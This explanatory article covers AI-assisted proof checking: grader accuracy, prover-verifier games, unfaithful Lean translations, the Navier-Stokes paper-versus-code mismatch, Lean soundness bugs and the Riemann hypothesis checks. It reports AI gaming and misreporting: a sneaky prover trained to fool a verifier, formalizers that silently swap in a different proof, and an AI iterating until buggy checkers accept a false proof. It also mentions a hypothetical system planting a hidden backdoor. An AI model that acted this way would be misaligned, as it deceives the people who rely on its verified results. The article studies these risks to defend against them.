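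Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People also judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately, although the game had trained that prover to convince a small model. The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder for people to spot, but this finding came from a pilot study with design flaws. The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for right answers, a loss of accuracy that the researchers call a "legibility tax". Training also requires problems with known answers, so the method can help with open problems only if the prover still writes clearly when solving them.

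### How accurate model graders are

Researchers also let models grade solutions without a person. These graders can have a very high *false-accept rate*, the share of wrong solutions that a grader accepts. *QEDBENCH* (2026) cites 2025 research in which model judges recognized over 96% of correct solutions but also accepted more than 75% of wrong ones.

Newer graders can do much better. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), a model voted eight times on whether each proof contained an error, and people checked 600 of the proofs. When the model voted "no error" all eight times, people accepted 91.3% of the proofs and found a substantive error in 7.5%. Even one dissenting vote was a useful warning, since people found substantive errors in 30.2% of those proofs.

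These percentages apply to proofs that got a given number of votes. The results also imply that about 7% of the proofs people rejected got all eight votes, which is the usual false-accept rate. The mix of proofs helped the grader's results, because people accepted almost half of them. If only one proof in 100 were right and the grader's error rates stayed the same, only about 10% of the proofs with all eight votes would be right.

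*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) passed a proof only if three model judges each passed it. Out of 1,000 proofs, the judges passed 45 that a human grader had failed and failed 76 that the human had passed. However, the human had given 32 of those 45 a grade of 4 or 5. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they could not grade a proof as mostly right with a gap. The human grader may also have been wrong on some proofs. Another model reviewed 40 of the disputed proofs without being told which verdict was the human's, and it agreed with the judges on 18 and with the human on 22.

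Experts also disagree with each other. *GTBench* (2026) measured agreement on proofs in graph theory, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.77, and agreement between a model grader and two of the experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.64. The model also seemed to have trouble detecting subtle errors in definitions in long proofs.

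Some AI graders are too strict. According to *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate assistants gave the same grade for solution quality 87% of the time, but a model agreed with them only 63% to 67% of the time. The model often found real mistakes but penalized them more heavily than the assistants did. It also sometimes lowered a grade because the student's approach differed from the instructor's, which would make it a poor judge of original proofs.

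A grader can be good at comparing AI models and still misjudge individual proofs, because some of its mistakes cancel out in an average. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the average grades that an automatic grader gave to 14 models had a correlation with human grades of 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones. The researchers still recommend that humans check individual results. In *QEDBENCH*, the model DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, close to the experts' 67.7%, but it was much harsher than the experts on some kinds of problem.

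Model graders can also catch mistakes that checking against a known answer would miss. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to find solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Measured against experts' judgments, the model scored 0.90, where 1 means no missed flaws and no false alarms.

### When the solver and the checker make the same mistakes

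Kirchner and colleagues found that their prover-verifier game worked when the verifier was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by the computing power used to train each. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The researchers suspect this is because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model, but they couldn't rule out badly chosen training settings.

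The eight votes on each proof in the textbook research also seem to share mistakes. If the votes were independent, a wrong proof with a 50% chance of getting each vote would get all eight about 0.4% of the time. In fact, about 7% of wrong proofs did, even though nearly nine in ten got six votes or fewer. Asking the same model again therefore adds much less than asking an independent checker would. Two different models may share fewer mistakes, but they may also have learned from much of the same text.

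A reader of Leike's January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved* makes a similar point about research. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, and this would stop working if one model, or several closely related ones, did all the research. Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting results many times. That would catch accidental mistakes, but a mistake in how the models understand a problem could appear in every replication.

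### Work without a formal specification

Leike hopes that AI systems will eventually do all the intellectual work of checking, so that people only have to say what they want. People can often say what they want when they see a particular result, even if they couldn't have written a specification. For example, a critic could tell the user that the verified program for sorting and removing duplicates returns nothing for [5, 3, 5, 2], and the user would know immediately that this was wrong. AI systems can also help check the specification itself, and one has found mistranslations in a Lean proof.

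Debate could do the same for larger programs. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' work on prover-estimator debate, one AI system writes a large change to a program and another claims that a function returns the wrong value. The dispute narrows to whether a library behaves as its documentation says, and then to which version of the library the company has installed. A person can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

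This approach works only if people can recognize a flaw once they see it. Leike accepts that they sometimes can't, especially if a system has hidden the flaw on purpose. For example, a malicious system could plant a secret weakness in an AI model by controlling the random numbers used to train it, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. Reviewers may also be unable to run suspicious code safely. Leike says that in such cases rewriting the code could be easier than finding the flaw.

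A system may also be right without being able to show why. Leike imagines a system writing code that works only if a certain number is prime. The system has a reliable "intuition" that the number is prime, but no evidence. An assistant could point out that the evidence is missing, and people would then have to reject the code, whether or not the system was honest. They might have to use slower code or do the task themselves.

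Researchers have so far made less progress with this method on the tasks that need it most. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike writes that his team at Anthropic hadn't made much progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", meaning difficult tasks without a clear standard of success, although its research on helping people supervise AI had focused on them for much of 2025. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has reliable answers don't benefit from careful reasoning, so AI assistance adds little.

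## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A proof assistant checks a proof against a formal statement, but mathematicians mostly write their results in ordinary prose. AI systems increasingly translate this prose into formal language, a task called *autoformalization*. A translation is *faithful* if it means the same as the prose.

An AI system may mistranslate the theorem, and Lean will then verify a different statement from the one intended. Or it may translate the theorem correctly but prove it by a different argument from the one in the written proof. In that case the theorem is true, but Lean hasn't checked the argument that people will read.

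### Mistakes in the statement

Leaving out a single word can make a formal statement differ from what was meant. For cubes, Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that a³ + b³ = c³ has no solution in positive whole numbers. Without "positive", the claim is false because 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and an AI system could disprove it in one line without refuting the theorem.

A statement can also contain a condition that nothing satisfies. Lean lets authors declare variables and assumptions ahead of a theorem. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) warns that inconsistent declarations can make a proof look believable when it isn't. If a file assumes that n is greater than 5 and less than 3, Lean will accept a proof of any claim about n, because no such n exists to serve as a counterexample. Rute, who was starting a discussion among Lean users, added that such tricks had been rare so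 far.

Unfinished definitions cause similar trouble. Suppose a theorem is meant to show that a certain graph (a set of points joined by lines) is planar, meaning that one can draw it without lines crossing. If the author has put in a placeholder definition that counts every graph as planar, the theorem will look right, but its proof will take one step.

Good definitions can take a lot of work. In December 2025, Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean, had over 4,000 lines of supporting files still to be added to Mathlib, Lean's main library. One contributor to Formal Conjectures said in Rute's discussion that he was writing supporting results about planar graphs. Anyone who relies on a statement in the collection may therefore also have to rely on definitions that few people have used.

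Mistakes from the library's conventions are probably the hardest to see. In Lean, a function has to return a value for every input of its type, so Mathlib sets 1/0 to 0. This is harmless if people remember it. But "some number x satisfies 1/x = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics and true in Lean, because x = 0 satisfies it.

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a subtler example, simplified here. A text defines n as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, because every natural number k equals k + 0. The text then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and claims that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

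An AI system might translate "the smallest" with Lean's `sInf`, which returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. In that case, n is 0 and r is 1, and Lean accepts the proof even though the number described in the text doesn't exist.

Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous than those that make it false. Nobody can prove a false statement, and the failure may lead someone to check it again. If the statement has become easier, an AI system may quickly find a valid proof, and people may think it has solved the original problem. When AI systems search a collection of open problems for ones they can prove, they are likely to find these easier statements early on.

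### How often translations are faithful

Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means the same thing as the original. If a system translates "there are infinitely many odd numbers" as "there are infinitely many prime numbers", Lean will accept a correct proof of the translation. Somebody has to compare the two statements, and the result can depend greatly on who does it.

In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. The resulting library had about 500,000 lines and 45,000 verified declarations, mostly definitions and theorems. Other AI systems did most of the checking that the translations were faithful to the textbooks.

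Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who looked at the library and disagreed with Meta. Meta had reported that the system formalized 56% of the target statements in one book, but a reader couldn't find any without a fatal error. Another reader found that the system had proved about 60% of the algebraic geometry book, exactly the part that Mathlib already contained, and had failed on the rest.

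These were forum comments on a small part of the library, so they don't give an error rate for the rest. But for the first book, Meta's figure was 56% and the reader's was 0%, and borderline cases can hardly explain such a large difference. AI judges were probably too lenient here, as they have been with some written proofs.

Bad specifications were also common in the vericoding and CLEVER benchmarks, but both consist of short programming tasks. Their error rates may not apply to research mathematics, where the definitions are harder but experts may check important statements more carefully.

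How hard it is to check a formal statement also depends on the theorem. Anthropic's 2026 formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, but the theorem's statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. A mathematician who knows a little Lean could check the statement in a few minutes. Checking whether the 13 million lines follow a particular written proof would take much longer.

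### A correct proof of a less interesting problem

Even with a perfect translation, people can get an answer to the wrong question if the original prose didn't capture what they wanted. The most prominent example is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so such a flow would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

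OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof on 8 September. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found it 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took a further 17 hours to write a version of the proof in Lean and verify it.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements about fluid flow. Under statements A and B, the flow always stays smooth when no external force acts on the fluid. Under statements C and D, which allow an external force, the flow can break down. OpenAI's agents proved C and D. In their solution, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force makes it form a vortex that gets thinner and faster until its speed becomes infinite.

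This doesn't settle whether A is true, because the equations might break down under a suitable force but never without one. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts who think about the problem have the version without a force in mind. On 17 September three mathematicians posted a proof that the breakdown disappears without the force, so OpenAI's method can't solve that version.

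OpenAI's agents didn't have to discover the external force, which Howlett describes as a loophole. The company had given statements C and D to some of the groups, and two mathematicians had spent several years developing a way to build a force that makes a fluid break down. One of them, Diego Córdoba, considers a force perfectly natural, since every known fluid is subject to one. The objection to this force is that it is very contrived and unlike anything in nature.

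Checking the Lean code more carefully wouldn't have helped, because the gap was in the official prose statement, which Charles Fefferman, a leading mathematician, wrote in 2000. Specialists had 26 years to study it and still ended up with a solution that many of them find unsatisfying, so a user who spends a few minutes on a specification can hardly expect to do better. Understanding AI reports that in November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

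### A formal proof that differs from the written one

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof as a 166-page paper and as Lean code. Few people were able to check the paper. In Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said he didn't think any human had completely verified it. Because Lean had confirmed the result, it was natural to assume that the confirmation applied to the paper too.

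Bastounis and colleagues showed in October that it doesn't. They begin with a much smaller example, the theorem that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1.$$

GPT-6 Astra received an incorrect proof that factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that neither factor is negative when x is at least −1. The factorization is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, but p(0) is 1. The claim about the factors is also wrong because x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1.

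They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is never negative in that range because a square is never negative. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might conclude that the original argument was right.

The researchers then compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code. At one point, the paper solves an equation of the form Nφ = F, where F is a known smooth function of two variables that repeats in both directions and N is a combination of derivatives. The paper needs to show that φ and its derivatives can't be large unless those of F are. If ‖F‖ₘ stands for the largest size that F or any of its derivatives up to order m reaches, the two versions are

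$$\text{paper:}\quad \|\varphi\|_m \le C_m \|F\|_{m+4}, \qquad \text{Lean:}\quad \|\varphi\|_m \le K_m \|F\|_{m+5},$$

where Cₘ and Kₘ are constants. To control φ and its first two derivatives, for example, the paper uses six derivatives of F and the Lean code uses seven. The Lean version is weaker, because the seventh derivatives of F could be enormous even if the first six are small.

Both versions break F into waves and add up their contributions. In the paper, the contribution of a wave with frequency k shrinks like 1/|k|³, which is just fast enough for the sum over all frequencies in two dimensions to be finite. The Lean code applies a more general lemma, in which the contributions shrink like 1/|k|⁴, and this requires one more derivative.

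The extra derivative evidently doesn't matter for the theorem, since the rest of the Lean proof works with the weaker estimate. The paper's stronger estimate also looks plausible, since its sum is finite. But Lean hasn't checked it, so anyone who wanted to use it would have to check it separately.

The other mismatch is in a step of the proof that two solutions are the same. It considers the difference w between their velocities and the difference π between their pressures, and limits how much the pressure contributes at the edge of a region of radius R. The limit in the paper is

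$$C\left(\frac{b^{3/2}+b^{1/2}}{R}+\frac{b^{3/4}}{R^{7/4}}\right),$$

and the one in Lean is

$$C\left(\frac{(1+b^{1/2})(1+aR)}{R^2}+\frac{b^{3/4}}{R^{7/4}}\right).$$

Here C is a constant that doesn't depend on R, b measures how large w is in the region, and a measures how quickly w changes from place to place. The last terms of the two limits agree, but a appears only in the Lean version, and there is no simple way to get from one limit to the other.

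The method also differs in this case. The paper cites a published theorem about the operators that recover the pressure from the velocity. The Lean proof uses an easier fact about the same operators, but this requires introducing the rate of change of w. One possible reason for the difference is that Lean requires a full proof of anything it uses, so citing the theorem would not be enough.

### Why translations drift

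Bastounis and colleagues explain the mismatches by the way AI systems typically write formal proofs:

1. The system receives a formal statement of the theorem and a written proof.
2. It drafts a Lean proof, with the written proof as a guide.
3. Lean checks the draft. If there is an error, the system revises the draft and tries again.
4. The system stops as soon as Lean accepts a draft.

Lean checks the draft against the formal statement but not against the written proof. If the written proof contains an error, a faithful translation will never pass, so the system can only finish by writing a different proof. If the written proof is correct but tedious to formalize, the system can save work by proving the statement another way.

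This helps someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, since the system can repair mistakes along the way. But the system leaves no sign of these repairs, which is a problem for someone who wants to know whether the written proof is right.

The researchers accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. They argue that the paper needs the same scrutiny as any other. They also predict, from a preliminary look, that OpenAI's proof about the related Euler equations contains substantial mismatches.

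Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI has confirmed the mismatch. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution. OpenAI can also point out that it called its code a formalization of the paper's *results*, which doesn't promise that every step will match. Still, readers who had trouble with a step in the paper could easily have thought that Lean had verified it.

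Many mathematicians had trouble reading the paper. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano said that it "is not written for humans". Mathematicians have kept working through it partly because the Lean verification made them confident that the effort would be worthwhile. The verification shows that a proof of the theorem exists, but the proof they are studying may not be the one that Lean checked.

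### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of translation. They describe a text that chooses a polynomial p and defines n as the smallest natural number for which

$$p(n, x_1, \ldots, x_9) = 0$$

has no solution in natural numbers. If there is such an n, an AI system can translate the definition. If there isn't, the system should refuse, because anything Lean accepts will be about some other number, like the 0 that `sInf` returned.

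A result that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970 shows how hard it can be to decide between these cases. For any computer program, one can write a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. Later work showed that nine unknowns are enough. The n in the text can therefore be the smallest input on which some program runs forever, and the translator then has to decide whether such an input exists.

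Suppose the translator had a device that could determine whether any program halts on a given input. The translator could ask about input 0, then 1, then 2, and so on. It would eventually find an input on which the program runs forever if there is one, but if the program halts on every input, it would go on asking forever. The researchers use standard results from logic to show that no cleverer use of the device avoids this problem, so deciding whether n exists is harder than the halting problem.

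They then use more complicated definitions of n, with longer chains of "there is" and "for every", to construct even harder cases. They summarize the result by saying that faithful autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem", meaning any problem solvable with a finite number of limits. The halting problem, for instance, takes one limit. A computer can run the program for longer and longer, answering "no" until the program halts and "yes" from then on. Its answer will eventually be right and stay right, although an observer may never know that it is final.

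This theorem applies to a translator that must handle every possible text and always reach a decision. A practical translator can do less. It can ask the author to prove that n exists, as a good referee would, or it can write "if n exists, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1", which is true whether or not n exists. Human translators can't solve the halting problem either, and they have produced a large library of formal mathematics.

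The difficulty also comes from the mathematics and has little to do with translation. Whether n exists is a question about polynomials, and it would be just as hard to answer if the text were already in Lean. Mathematicians writing ordinary papers usually know that the objects they define exist, and have often proved it.

The theorem doesn't explain the mistakes in real translations either. A reader can see that m + 4 and m + 5 differ without solving an undecidable problem, and could find the errors in Meta's library by looking. The theorem implies mistranslation only for some texts, so it doesn't fully support the researchers' conclusion that current methods are "doomed to mistranslate". It does rule out software that could certify every translation without the author's help. It is also a reason to look closely at phrases such as "the smallest", "the limit" and "the derivative", where Lean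 may supply a default value if the thing doesn't exist.

### What can reduce the risk

One precaution is to write the formal statement before anyone looks for a proof. Rute recommends "challenge files", which contain the theorem with a gap where the proof should be. Programs such as SafeVerify and Comparator can then check that a finished proof fills the gap without changing the theorem or adding assumptions.

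The people who write these files can still make mistakes, so users need to trust them or check the statements. Checking is easiest for famous problems, because many people can inspect one statement and every later attempt can use it. In December 2025, a participant in Rute's discussion thought people had already checked Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis thoroughly.

Another participant pointed out that a lemma in somebody's preprint is much harder to check. Even if the author is honest and helpful, an average referee will struggle to tell whether the theorem in Lean is the one in the paper. OpenAI's estimate with m + 4 derivatives is a lemma of this kind. Nobody had written a standard version of it in advance or had much reason to.

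People can also test a definition by proving simple facts about it. To test a definition of planar graphs, they could prove that a triangle is planar and that five points all joined to each other are not. The placeholder that counted every graph as planar would fail the second test. For a theorem with several conditions, an example that satisfies all of them shows that they aren't contradictory. For a statement about "the smallest n", a proof that some such n exists rules out the default value. These lemmas are usually much easier to prove than the main theorem, but like test cases, they only catch mistakes that somebody thought to look for.

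Several people or AI systems can translate the same theorem independently and then look for a formal proof that their versions are equivalent. If one of them leaves out a condition, the attempt will probably fail. Agreement is less convincing if the translators are likely to make the same mistake. Two language models might both translate "the smallest" as `sInf`, and their versions would be easy to prove equivalent in Lean. The same problem arises if the original prose is ambiguous or states the wrong question. Two careful translators could both have formalized statement C of the Navier–Stokes problem without noticing that most experts were interested in A.

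With back-translation, an AI system turns the Lean code back into prose so that a person can compare it with the original. This would show that "odd" had become "prime". But Bastounis and colleagues object that somebody then has to check that the back-translation is faithful and that its reasoning matches the original argument. Back-translation is therefore more useful for a theorem's statement, which a person can compare line by line, than for a proof of many thousands of lines. It can also hide a mistake, because a model translating `sInf` may well write "the smallest", and the prose will then match the original.

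AI systems may be better at finding mismatches than at avoiding them. Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that the mismatch between the two estimates in OpenAI's paper was found only after two weeks of detailed checking. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra about the estimates, it described the difference and its source in just over three minutes each time. The questions named the relevant lemma or bound, which made the task easier. The researchers still had to confirm the answers by hand, but confirming a reported mismatch takes less work than searching 166 pages for one.

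To check a written proof more thoroughly, its authors could treat every lemma as a small challenge file. They would state each lemma formally, exactly as it appears in the paper, and the AI system would have to prove each statement, unchanged, from the earlier ones. The system could no longer replace m + 4 with m + 5, or change the limit on the pressure, without failing the check. It could still use a different argument inside a lemma, but readers would know that all the intermediate claims were correct. But somebody would have to compare every formal lemma with the paper, and the system would lose some of the freedom that helps it find a proof.

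## Whether the proof checker can be trusted

A correct formal statement is of little use if the proof assistant accepts false proofs of it. The kernel is only a small part of Lean. A lot of other software processes an author's file before the message appears that the proof has passed, and in 2026 people found serious errors in both the kernel and this other software.

### What a Lean verdict depends on

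Someone who wants to rely on Lean's verdict has to be sure of five things:

- The kernel applies the rules of Lean's logic correctly.
- The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.
- The proof has no gaps. Authors can write `sorry` in place of a proof they haven't finished, and the file will still compile, with a warning.
- The proof doesn't hand any steps to the compiler.
- The source files don't interfere with the checking.

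Most mathematicians accept the three axioms without hesitation. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof treat different objects as equal when they count as the same for some purpose, as 1/2 and 2/4 do. The third is a form of the axiom of choice, which lets a proof pick a member of a nonempty collection without saying which one. Any further axiom needs a closer look, because a file that assumed the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could "prove" it in one line.

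Lean's kernel can work through a long calculation using the logical definitions, but this is slow. With the command `native_decide`, Lean instead turns the calculation into machine code, runs it and adds the result as an axiom. This is faster, but it makes the compiler part of the trusted base.

Lean can print the axioms behind a theorem, which reveals extra axioms, gaps and uses of the compiler, but not whether a file has interfered with the checking. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, points out that a file can give a familiar symbol, such as a plus sign, a new meaning. Lean will then accept a statement that looks false, and the printout will look normal. The kernel is still working correctly, since the statement is true under the new meaning.

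A malicious file can do more than this, because Lean is also a general-purpose programming language and can run an author's code while building a project. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that such code can spoil the verification or destroy files. In a discussion between Hernández and Rute (2025), Hernández recalled a proposal for a blockchain of verified Lean proofs. Other users immediately thought of many ways to cheat it.

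The usual protection is to *export* the proof. A program writes the definitions, statements and proof terms to a data file, which contains no executable code, and a separate checker reads the file. As *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains, the user then doesn't have to trust the program that produced the proof, however complicated it is, because the proof has to be in the kernel's own language. Without an export, the user also has to trust Lean's parser and the software that fills in details authors leave out. Either way, the user has to trust the operating system and the hardware.

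Comparator, the program that checks a finished proof against a challenge file, works on an export too. It also compares the theorem with the trusted statement, so it would detect a change in the meaning of the plus sign.

### Bugs that the proofs about lean-zip didn't cover

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how a programmer had Claude look for bugs in lean-zip in April 2026. The compression library has a proof that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation because Claude might have given up early if it knew the code was verified.

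Claude mainly used *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to make it fail. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times. They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but found two other bugs.

One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives. An archive records the size of its contents, and lean-zip used this number without comparing it with the size of the file. A tiny archive with a recorded size of several exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and crash. An attacker could use this to stop a service that opens other people's archives. Nobody had proved any theorems about that part of the code.

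The other bug was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. When a program asks for memory to store a sequence of bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. A 64-bit number can't be larger than 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, and a sum that goes over this limit starts again from zero, like an old car's odometer. For the largest possible request, the runtime therefore calculated

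$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

and set aside only 23 bytes. The program could then write far beyond them and damage whatever was stored next. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a fix was awaiting approval when the article appeared.

The theorem about lean-zip is about functions in Lean's logic, and the kernel checks it without running lean-zip. The runtime matters when someone concludes from the theorem that the program on their computer will behave correctly. The article says that every Lean proof assumes the runtime is correct, which overstates the danger for mathematics. A theorem about prime numbers doesn't require any conclusion about a running program, although some proof checkers are written in Lean and use the same runtime.

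The article compares the result with earlier tests of CompCert, a verified C compiler. Those tests found no bugs in the parts of the compiler that had proofs, but found some in an unproved part.

### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026, soon after Anthropic announced its 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, the security company Trail of Bits showed a "proof" of the theorem that fit in a screenshot, with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is a whole number greater than 2.

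Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* traces the error to a function that cuts a piece out of a text. Lean has a logical definition of this function for use in proofs and a machine-code version for speed. On one extreme input, the logical definition gave an empty text and the machine code gave a nonempty one. The false proof obtained the first result by ordinary evaluation and the second with `native_decide`, and concluded that an empty text is the same as a nonempty one. In Lean's logic, as in ordinary mathematics, any statement follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

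The failure was therefore in the compiled code, and the kernel correctly applied its rules to a false axiom. A careful reader would have seen a warning in the axiom printout, which listed a fourth axiom that `native_decide` had added. Anthropic's formalization could be affected only if some of its steps also rely on the compiler, which the same printout would show.

Trail of Bits found the error while using GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, to test a method of reviewing code. Lean's developers fixed the memory-safety problem about three hours after the report, and corrected the difference between the two versions of the function five days after the report.

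### Errors in the kernel

Two errors found in July were more serious, because they were in the kernel. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could make it accept any theorem. Lean (2026) released a fix on 22 July and noted that such a program could already cheat the check in more direct ways. Checking an export with Comparator was safe, because this method runs the author's code and the kernel separately.

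Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving any positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, always leads to 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it.

De Moura explained the error in an analysis quoted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel handles certain complicated type definitions by creating simpler ones. In some cases this dropped part of the original definition, so the kernel never checked that part. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers proposed a fix within an hour. Lean (2026) warned that this error could also get past Comparator.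 Exporting didn't help, because the defect was in the proof itself.

The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug that let through the kind of expression the disproof contained. Its developers had fixed this bug a week earlier, after somebody reported it, so the current version would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

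De Moura concludes that an independent checker is still useful, since the false proof needed two different bugs, but that people have to keep both programs up to date. This is reasonable, although the disproof also shows why one can't just multiply each checker's chance of failing. An accidental false proof would be very unlikely to hit bugs in both checkers, but an AI system that keeps changing a proof until both accept it is searching for one that does, even if nobody told it to cheat.

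The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* argues that the episode is a sign that Lean's kernel does too much. If other software turned complicated definitions into simple ones before they reached the kernel, a mistake in that software could not make the kernel accept a false theorem. The post also acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle. Lean (2026) made further corrections on 21 August, making the kernel reject another kind of malformed type definition that could previously escape its checks.

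### How people checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

By the time Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, people who check Lean proofs had good reason to be careful. He published a four-page note and a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in a joint statement that both the statement and the proof were correct. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the checks, which covered the following steps:

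1. **Copying and compiling.** On the day of the release, an independent project confirmed that its copy matched Alpöge's files, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without an error. Dozens of other people also compiled the library successfully, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports.
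2. **Listing the axioms.** The five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof therefore has no gaps, hands no steps to the compiler and doesn't assume the hypothesis.
3. **Comparing the statements.** Two separate tools confirmed that the five theorems match the intended statements, including the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib.
4. **Exporting the proof.** The checkers read an inert export, which kept them away from any malicious code in the source files, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains.
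5. **Running independent checkers.** Nanoda accepted the whole export in about 28 minutes, and a checker called con-leche in about three. A third, lean4lean, accepted all 175,187 files. Five of them at first exceeded a limit on the number of steps but passed once Sutherland raised it, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).
6. **Rebuilding the export.** A separate machine without a network connection rebuilt the project from the source. As ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports, the new export was identical to the first in every one of its more than 61.5 billion bytes.

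The rebuild connects the export with the files Alpöge published and makes a random hardware fault or a tampered copy very unlikely. It adds less to the evidence that the hypothesis is true, because a valid proof in the export would establish the hypothesis wherever the file came from.

The comparison of statements was unusually easy, because the formal statement was older than the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they added it to Mathlib as part of a larger theory. In ordinary notation, the statement is that for every complex number s,

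$$\zeta(s) = 0,\ \ s \ne 1,\ \ s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \ldots\} \;\Longrightarrow\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Here ζ is the zeta function, and Re(s) is the real part of s. The hypothesis leaves out the negative even numbers, where ζ is also zero. In ordinary mathematics ζ has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must return something, so the condition s ≠ 1 ensures that the value Lean returns there makes no difference.

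The statement would still be wrong if Mathlib's definition of ζ were wrong. But Loeffler and Stoll's project also used closely related functions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a known result about prime numbers. A serious mistake in the definitions would probably have interfered with that proof. Sutherland also tested whether Alpöge's proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

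Alpöge's library proves the original hypothesis and the corresponding statement for all Dirichlet L-functions, and the certification covers both. These functions are relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, how many primes end in 7. The certification doesn't cover the broader families of functions for which mathematicians have made similar conjectures.

On 22 November two checks were still running, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). One ran Lean's official kernel on the whole export, and the other repeated the process from beginning to end. The official kernel had already accepted each file separately, so these checks would mainly rule out a problem in how the files fit together. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved that day, but its prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

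### Which checkers come with a soundness proof

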